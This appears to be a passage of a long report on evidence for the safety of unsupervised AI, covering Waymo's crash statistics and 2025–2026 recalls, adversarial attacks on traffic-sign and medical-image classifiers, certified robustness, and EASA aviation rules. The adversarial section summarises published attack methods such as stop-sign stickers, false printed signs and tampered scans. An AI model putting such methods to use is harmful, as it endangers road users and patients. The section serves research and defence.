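The intervals, which are not Waymo's own, are calculated from the number of crashes its rates imply (about 183, 80 and 3). They assume that the human rate is exactly right, so they allow for chance but not for error in the human estimate.

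The reduction varies a lot by crash type. The next table compares the injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance with those Waymo's cars had, again with approximate intervals.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
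| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo doesn't assign fault, so these counts don't show how often another driver rear-ended a robotaxi.

Waymo's own researchers wrote the studies behind these figures. The latest to pass peer review, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and breaks the crashes down by type. Its main results were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which is close to the newer figures. An earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

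Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared liability claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Three of the six researchers also worked on Waymo's crash studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a follow-up at 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

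### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo reports any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, while human drivers often don't call the police even after an injury. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with all police reports would therefore make its cars look far more dangerous than they are. Waymo focuses on crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag because both sets of reports cover those crashes more completely.

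The researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and the types of road that Waymo's cars use, and they exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a Waymo crash normally involves one Waymo and another vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would therefore lower the human rate by more than 40%.

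The next step adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their citywide average is 3.2. If Waymo does 60% of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 5.6. This adjustment probably helps to explain why the human injury rate is 6.71 in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.86, so most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles comes from the human rates.

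Finally, the researchers adjust the human injury rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so they divide the reported rate by 0.68. The size of this correction is uncertain and may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The researchers don't correct the rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably favours human drivers.

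### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as well as people in old cars without automatic braking. A careful driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how its service changes the present level of safety. It also cites the Swiss Re follow-up, which compared its cars with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. That is a good answer about old cars, but nobody can make a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers because there are no reliable figures for how many miles they drive.

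Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that its injury count includes everyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction.

The comparison doesn't fully adjust for weather or time of day. Human mileage figures are annual averages, so researchers can't separate the miles people drive at night, when crashes are more frequent. None of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the results don't apply to driving in general.

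The 95% reduction in serious injuries depends on very few cases. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report records it as incapacitating or fatal, and classes the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%, which would still be a large benefit.

Waymo publishes the crash list, the mileage and the data on human drivers so that others can repeat the calculation. This makes the results hard to dismiss just because Waymo produced them, though outsiders still rely on the company for the mileage and the original crash reports. The evidence on injuries is strong, because the human benchmark would have to be wrong by more than a factor of five to remove Waymo's advantage.

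### How many miles without a death are enough

Deaths need much more driving than injuries. If a car causes r deaths per mile and each mile is independent, the probability of no deaths in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Setting this probability to 5% gives rn = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true death rate per mile were higher than 3 ÷ n, there would have been at least a 95% chance of a death in n miles.

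Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car was no worse, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

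Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost that distance. But it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven far enough to get a statistically significant result for them. If there had been no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is just above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, so even a perfect record wouldn't quite rule out a rate worse than the human one. One death would raise the bound to 1.7 and two would raise it to 2.3. Showing that the cars cause at most half as many deaths as human drivers would take 550 million miles without any. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would reach 550 million towards the end of 2027.

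The national death rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it isn't a close match for city driving. Serious injuries can be compared locally, and Waymo reports none in three of its five areas.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

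Waymo lists a 100% reduction for all three. In Los Angeles the cars are clearly safer than human drivers on this measure. In Atlanta human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, so Waymo could have had none by luck.

### New software and new cities

The calculation assumes that r stays the same for all n miles. Waymo has changed its software many times and added cities since its first driverless trips. A mile that an old version drove in Phoenix in 2022 is weak evidence about how the current version will handle a storm in San Antonio.

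Counting only the miles driven by the current software version would leave too little data. At the early 2026 pace, a release that stays on the road for two months covers about 33 million miles. Even if nobody dies in that time, the upper bound on the death rate is 9 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. The count would then start again when the developer replaced the software.

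Waymo defends pooling by arguing that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' systems when studying automatic emergency braking. This is reasonable for measuring the average effect of the service so far. Successive releases also share most of their code and training data, so the old miles keep some value. Insurers handle such cases with credibility weighting, a standard method that gives past claims partial weight based on how informative they are about the new risk. That weight is hard to choose when a small software change can cause a new kind of failure.

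Simulation lets a company test each new version of its driving system in the same dangerous situations before it carries passengers. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also compares its cars' reactions with those of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, a much higher standard than the average human driver.

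These tests give useful evidence about deaths without waiting for them to occur. But they cover only the situations someone chose to include, so a reconstruction of fatal collisions wouldn't test whether the car stays stopped for a school bus. The simulated drivers also may not behave as real ones would.

### Waymo's criteria for a driverless release

Waymo says it decides whether a car is safe enough by testing every candidate release against acceptance criteria, rather than from its crash record. Its stated goal is "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers group the possible hazards and set criteria for them. The tests cover the vehicle itself, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. The results go into a safety case, which the company says includes an independent analysis of whether the process is appropriate. Crash data from the road serve as a later check.

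This order is right, since a company can't use a release's own crash record to decide whether to release it. But Waymo's public description doesn't include numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't tell what collision rate in simulation would stop a release, or how many school-bus encounters a new version has to pass.

Waymo also argues against waiting for perfection, citing RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a strong argument for starting a service whose cars are safer than human drivers on average, but a weaker one for keeping cars near schools while they have a known fault, because a company can suspend service there and continue it elsewhere.

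### The school-bus failures

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how its cars came to break this rule. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 it finished a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly predict that the car was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

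The existing rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. The new prediction method was presumably meant as an improvement, and the car could still recognise the bus. The fault arose from combining the rule with the new method, so a test of either one alone could have missed it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of a robotaxi driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December, it filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles.

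Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations from its buses. In one, a Waymo passed while a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

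The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and doesn't always follow, as the first known case in 2025 didn't lead to a citation.

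The update may well have removed the fault Waymo described. But a car can pass a bus for other reasons, and in at least one later case a remote worker gave the car wrong information. A company that reports a fault as fixed should therefore show that the dangerous behaviour has stopped, whatever caused it.

### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Four more recalls in 2026 concerned scenes that the cars misread or responded to wrongly.

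| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3,791 | Slow down for floodwater, then drive into it | Tighter weather limits; software fix still in development in May |
| June | 3,871 | Drive at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update from 16 June; similar incidents in autumn |
| November | 4,488 | Enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving | No freeway trips; software fix in development |
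| November | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update completed on 6 November |

The flood recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where an empty car entered an impassable road with a 40 mph limit. According to the defect report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), a car may slow and then drive into standing water. The sensors evidently detected something, but the software didn't treat the road as closed.

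The construction-zone recall covers 13 incidents. The Washington Times (2026) lists one near Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco area on 18 May, when the cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These need different repairs, because better cone recognition won't help a car that has already detected the cones but gives priority to avoiding another hazard.

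Waymo's software update did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. Its cars had eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

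Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. The recall over police signals followed a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would usually remember that the officer was still there.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

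These failures hardly affect Waymo's published safety figures. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so they don't raise the injury rate, and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Waymo can be right that it has far fewer injury crashes, and NHTSA can also be right to be concerned about school buses.

The injury rate might not show the problem even if the violations started to hurt children. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they meet 3,000 a week for 36 school weeks a year, pass one in 1,000 illegally, and hit a child in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. They would hit a child about once every nine years. At 200 million miles a year and 0.67 injury crashes per million, the same fleet would have about 134 injury crashes every year, so one more every nine years would barely change the rate.

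A more useful measure would be illegal passes per bus encounter, for Waymo and for human drivers. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the numbers. Waymo's cars may be better than people even at stopping for buses.

Even so, a fleet's errors differ from those of individual drivers because every car runs the same software. An error that one car makes in a particular scene is likely to recur when another car meets that scene. In one day, seven cars drove through the same kind of lane closure. Shared software also makes errors faster to fix, since Waymo could update more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But an update works only if Waymo has found the right cause, and the cars kept making similar mistakes around school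 buses and in construction zones after the updates.

The average also can't be used to judge whether a car drove carefully enough before a particular crash. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious with so many children nearby. The collision counts as one injury crash in Waymo's statistics whatever NHTSA decides.

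### What remote assistance does

When a Waymo's software can't interpret a scene, it can request help from a remote agent, a person who sees information from the car. The agent gives information or advice while the software continues to steer and brake. In Tesla's service, by contrast, a person can take over and drive the car remotely. A Waymo agent can't watch every car continuously and couldn't be relied on to stop one that is about to hit somebody.

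A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how the arrangement can fail. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was picking up students and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent an agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

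The software had stopped correctly, but one wrong answer from a person was enough to lead the car to break the law. In the formula for harmful misses, a person counts as a second safeguard only if the software and the person must both be wrong before the car does something dangerous, which was not the case here.

Waymo's service is unsupervised in the sense that matters most for collisions, because nobody checks each decision before the car acts. But the cars can request help from remote staff, so the crash record measures the software and the staff together. Waymo doesn't state on its safety page how often the cars request help or how often the staff's answers are wrong. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice.

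The arrangement has the same weakness as screening software that sends difficult scans to a radiologist, because it works only if the car detects that it needs help. If the car fails to detect a construction zone, it may drive in without requesting help. For school buses, Waymo could require the car to stay where it is until its own sensors show that the stop arm has folded away, even if an agent says the road is clear. The car would sometimes block traffic for longer than necessary, but an agent's wrong answer alone could no longer send it past the bus.

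## Altered road signs and scans: deliberate attacks and robustness guarantees

The failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also make a vision system fail deliberately with an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have fooled models with altered road signs and medical images in the laboratory, but the road sign attacks have worked much less reliably on cars that people can buy. One proposed defence is a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's output. Whether regulators should demand certificates before unsupervised use depends on which attacks and accidents the certificates cover.

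### The first altered signs and scans

For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. A sign classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In one example, the network classified a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

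The researchers had built the classifier themselves and had full access to it. It also only had to name signs already cropped from the picture, while a car's software has to find them first. Another group reported in 2017 that altered signs didn't fool networks that find objects, but Eykholt's group soon extended its attack to one such network.

Samuel Finlayson and colleagues raised the same concern about medicine in the journal *Science* in 2019, after experiments on classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Changes too small for a person to notice reversed the diagnosis. Finlayson's group altered image files rather than physical objects, so the changes didn't have to work across different distances, weather conditions or camera angles.

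### Tests on commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got a less alarming result from a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four recent cars, from brands that sell well in the United States, past signs altered by three published methods. The alterations were meant to keep the cars from registering a stop sign or a 25 mph limit.

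The attacks succeeded in two of the 30 tests (6.67%) across all combinations of car, sign and attack. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks that the attacker had not seen. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, and both attacks worked in all three runs, so the low average understates the risk to people who drive that model.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, these cars still registered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach, whereas a false sign only has to work once. If the approach contains m separate moments and an attack succeeds in each with probability x, independently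 of the others, then:

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it hides a real sign only 3% of the time, because it must work at all five, but gets a false sign registered 97% of the time, because it needs to work only once. Laboratory studies usually averaged the success rate over all the frames, which would give 50% in both cases. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of signs it had already detected, the estimated success rate of Eykholt's method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even against the network it was designed for.

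Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The researchers also had to design the stickers using public networks, because manufacturers keep theirs secret, and a sticker that exploits a weakness in one network may not work on another. They tested at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, so the results may differ at normal speeds or in poor light.

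Newer evidence supports the prediction that false signs are the easier attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of printed images placed beside or in front of two commercial cars. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of the runs. Only 21% of the people surveyed thought such images showed a real sign. The researchers tested braking only in simulation, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

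Filters that look for suspicious patches were a poor defence in that study. One cut the attack's success rate to 44% but also reduced the detection rate for genuine signs to 4%. Another left genuine signs almost unaffected, but the attack still worked 83% of the time.

### From a fooled network to a dangerous car

A successful attack on one part of a driving system may not change what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which also included tracking, planning and control. A tracker can keep following an object even when the detector misses it for several frames. But the paper also cites an attack in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

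Much less is known about cars that use one network from camera to steering. According to *AD²* (2026), researchers have hardly studied attacks on such systems in closed-loop tests, in which each steering decision changes what the camera records next. These systems have no separate tracker, which could make them easier to attack, but the network may have learned to do the tracking itself.

### Who would attack, and how

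An attacker doesn't need access to the car. Anyone can reach a road sign, and an image on a billboard or the back of a van could affect every vehicle that passes. But few people would profit from making a stranger's car miss a stop sign. Vandals and people who want to cause a crash have simpler methods, such as removing the sign, which also works on human drivers. A false sign is more useful to someone who wants to disrupt a robotaxi service, because human drivers would ignore it while every car in the fleet might brake.

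Attackers have clearer motives in medicine, and Finlayson's group emphasised money. A clinic that earns more from treating patients might alter images so that an insurer's software approves the treatment. A patient might also want a normal result, for example to keep a pilot's licence. But these attackers need access to the image before the software processes it, so they are mostly limited to hospital staff, suppliers and people who have broken into the network. Anyone with that access could often submit another patient's scan or change the report instead.

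Both kinds of attack are more serious when the software works unsupervised. A driver can ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, and a radiologist would usually diagnose an imperceptibly altered scan correctly, because the tumour is still visible. Without a driver or radiologist, the software has to resist the attack or detect it.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training includes altered images in the training data. Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each image:

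min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the change an attacker makes, and ε is the largest change allowed. L measures the error in the network's output f. For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the changes that increase the error most (the inner maximum). It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images (the outer minimum). The search makes training several times slower.

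Adversarial training also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "deer". Accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network was right only 45.8% of the time under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also reports that putting more weight on robustness raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean images.

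Madry's figures give a rough idea of when adversarial training would be worthwhile. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training gains 45.8 points of accuracy on attacked images and loses 7.9 points on the rest, so it reduces total errors only if more than about one image in seven is attacked. Few clinics or roads could face attacks that often. A developer might still accept the loss if attacks cause much worse harm than ordinary errors, but lower accuracy in eye screening would affect patients every day, even if nobody ever attacked the software.

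Adversarial training also gives no guarantee. It protects against the changes that the search found, and a better search may find others.

### Certificates by randomised smoothing

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm mathematical footing in 2019. It works with any classifier and has four steps:

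1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and count how often it chooses each class. The most common class, A, is the output.
3. Use the counts to calculate a cautious low estimate of A's true share, pA, and a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, pB.
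4. If pA is larger than pB, calculate the certified radius R. Otherwise, decline to decide and use the fallback.

The radius is:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No change smaller than R can alter the output. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same.

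Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier would label at least 90% of the noisy copies of a retinal photograph "refer" and at most 10% "clear". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, so an attacker can't change the result from "refer" to "clear" with any alteration smaller than 0.64.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise is heavy enough to hide a microaneurysm a few pixels wide. Using more copies also increases the radius, but slowly. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the radius is about 1.2 if 1,000 copies all get the same result, and about 1.9 if 100,000 do.

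In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. That would be impractical for a car that processes 20 frames a second from several cameras, but less of a problem for mammograms, which don't need immediate results. They also argue that security-critical uses can't tolerate smoothing's small chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%. This objection is weak for medical imaging because diagnostic errors are far more common than false certificates. IDx-DR, for example, missed about one diseased patient in eight.

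### How much networks can certify today

Hu and colleagues use a different method, which needs only one run per image and gives certificates that hold with certainty. They design the network so that its scores change by at most K times the change in the image, where K is a fixed number called a Lipschitz bound. If a positive score means "disease" and a scan scores 0.6 with K equal to 1, the image has to change by at least 0.6 before the score can reach zero.

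Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. The table shows Hu and colleagues' best results. ImageNet is the harder test because it has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

| Image set | Certified radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
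| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters (adjustable weights), yet their ordinary accuracy is far below the 80% or more that uncertified networks commonly reach. Smoothing does better at the larger radius. In 2019, Cohen's group had already used it to certify about 37% of a sample of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.

Formal verifiers are programs that try to prove robustness for networks that weren't designed for it. They calculate the range of values each layer could produce if the input changed within the limit, and check whether any of those values could lead to a different class. Exact verifiers are slow. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, cut the average time to verify a set of small test images from 13 hours to 5 by checking similar images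 together. They point out that such results don't guarantee robustness for images outside the test set, such as future patients' scans.

Verification of driving and medical networks is still at the research stage. For a 2023 competition, Andreea Postovan and Mădălina Eraşcu supplied traffic-sign networks with 905,000 to 1.7 million parameters and allowed each pixel value to change by 1 to 15 steps out of 255. Four of the seven tools could handle these networks. Each solved between 6 and 36 of the 45 problems, and together they gave a few wrong answers. In medicine, Othmane Laousy and colleagues used smoothing in 2023 to certify networks that outline structures in chest X-rays, skin images and colonoscopies.

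### The same network trained ten times

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same design and data give slightly different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random starting point. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. They then used a leading verifier to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that changing every pixel value by up to 0.007 couldn't alter the output.

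On average it succeeded for 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. That deviation is larger than any improvement in the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao surveyed, including the 8-point gain on ImageNet by Hu and colleagues. None of the 11 papers reported how much its results varied between runs.

Part of this spread comes from the size of change Le and Cao chose. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so in this range a slight difference in how much change a network tolerates greatly alters its share. The networks were also tiny and trained in the ordinary way, and the verifier stopped after five minutes per image. Networks designed for certification may vary less, so the 28.9 points may not apply to them. On photographs of Martian frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

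A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates. This worked for the digits, where networks that did well on half of the images also did well on the other half (a correlation of at least 0.97). On the Martian photographs the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so the best network in one test could be ordinary in the next. A regulator would therefore need certificates for the exact version in use, on images the developer didn't use to choose it.

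### Whether to require certificates

The case for requiring certificates is that an attacker who searches for a network's weakest point may find a change that no tester tried, and only a proof can rule out such a change.

But the changes that current proofs cover are very small. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about two-thirds of one step out of 255. Haze that brightened every value by a tenth would be a change of size 39. A sticker that covered 1% of the image and altered the values there by half would be a change of about 19, so a certificate of radius 1 wouldn't cover the attack on the stop sign. A new scanner can change every pixel by more than the certificate allows, and an image of an overturned lorry differs too much from any familiar image to be covered.

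A certificate also doesn't show that the output is right. If the software misses a tumour and reports the scan as normal, that result may still have a valid certificate, which guarantees only that the software would also miss the tumour in a slightly different image.

Some researchers are trying to certify robustness to more realistic changes. Robey's dissertation has a chapter on real-world distribution shifts, and other work covers objects that turn or move in front of a car's camera and lidar. These proofs depend on a mathematical model of the change, so a proof about simulated fog holds for real fog only if the simulation includes everything real fog does to the image.

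Supporters of robustness guarantees can fairly reply that ruling out one class of failure with certainty is valuable even if others remain. How valuable depends on how likely that failure would otherwise be and what must be given up to get the guarantee.

In medical imaging, a robustness certificate rules out failures caused by invisible tampering with an image file, for which there is a plausible motive. Digital signatures can protect against most of this tampering without reducing diagnostic accuracy. The scanner signs each file, and the software rejects any file that has changed since, whatever the size of the change. Signatures don't stop a dishonest clinic that controls the scanner, so a certificate could still be useful where an insurer's software approves payments from images that clinics submit. For screening software that reports normal scans, the accuracy currently lost through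 certification would probably harm more patients than tampering would.

For driving, a certificate against tiny pixel changes is of very little use. People at the roadside alter physical objects, which usually changes the image by far more than the certified radius, and someone who could change individual pixel values inside the car's computer might also be able to control the steering. Regulators would learn more by requiring companies to drive complete cars past altered and false signs at normal speeds. The car can also check a sign against other information. If the camera registers a 5 km/h limit on a motorway where the map gives 120 and surrounding traffic hasn't slowed, that mismatch is a good reason for the software not to brake hard.

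## Landing an aircraft by camera: requirements written before deployment

Aviation authorities approve equipment before passengers depend on it, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to decide what evidence it would accept for a neural network. One of its main examples is a camera system that finds the runway during landing. EASA worked out the first requirements with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of vision systems for aircraft, in two joint studies from 2020 and 2021. The US Federal Aviation Administration reported on flight tests of the system in 2022.

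In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA tests its requirements on Daedalean's system. The system is for general aviation (mostly private flying in small aircraft) and works on hard runways in daylight and clear weather. Its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. A network marks the four corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software uses these corners to calculate the aircraft's position and its distance from the planned descent path. The pilot sees the result on a display, as with a radio landing system, but the airport needs no special equipment.

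### The levels EASA covers

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they take from the person using them.

| Level | Division of work | Example | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Software gives information | Daedalean's runway display | Published 2024 |
| 1B | Software suggests, the pilot decides | Radio frequency for the pilot to confirm | Published 2024 |
| 2A | Software acts on set tasks, and the crew can override it | Boeing's experimental taxiing system | Published 2024 |
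| 2B | Software and pilot share tasks and can reassign them | Virtual co-pilot | Published 2024 |
| 3A | Software acts, and a person steps in only for safety | One operator supervising many drones | Draft 2026 |
| 3B | Software acts with no person involved | None given | Draft 2026 |

Unsupervised use begins at Level 3, which the 2024 guidance leaves out. That guidance also excludes networks that keep learning after approval.

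Aviation regulators grade equipment from A, the most critical, to E, according to how much harm a failure could do. EASA also won't at first accept neural networks at levels A or B, because it says developers don't yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest requirements at those levels. A failure of the runway system could be "hazardous", the second-worst category, which normally requires level B on a large airliner. Small aircraft can often use a lower level, so the system might be acceptable in a four-seater but not in an airliner.

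None of this is final law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). A second proposal, for specific parts of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

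In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next guidance, the first to cover Level 3, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still describes both the draft and the specifications as proposals. Meanwhile, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

### From operating conditions to a failure budget

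A developer must first define the operational design domain. For the runway system, this covers altitude, descent angle, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. These conditions determine which images the developer must collect.

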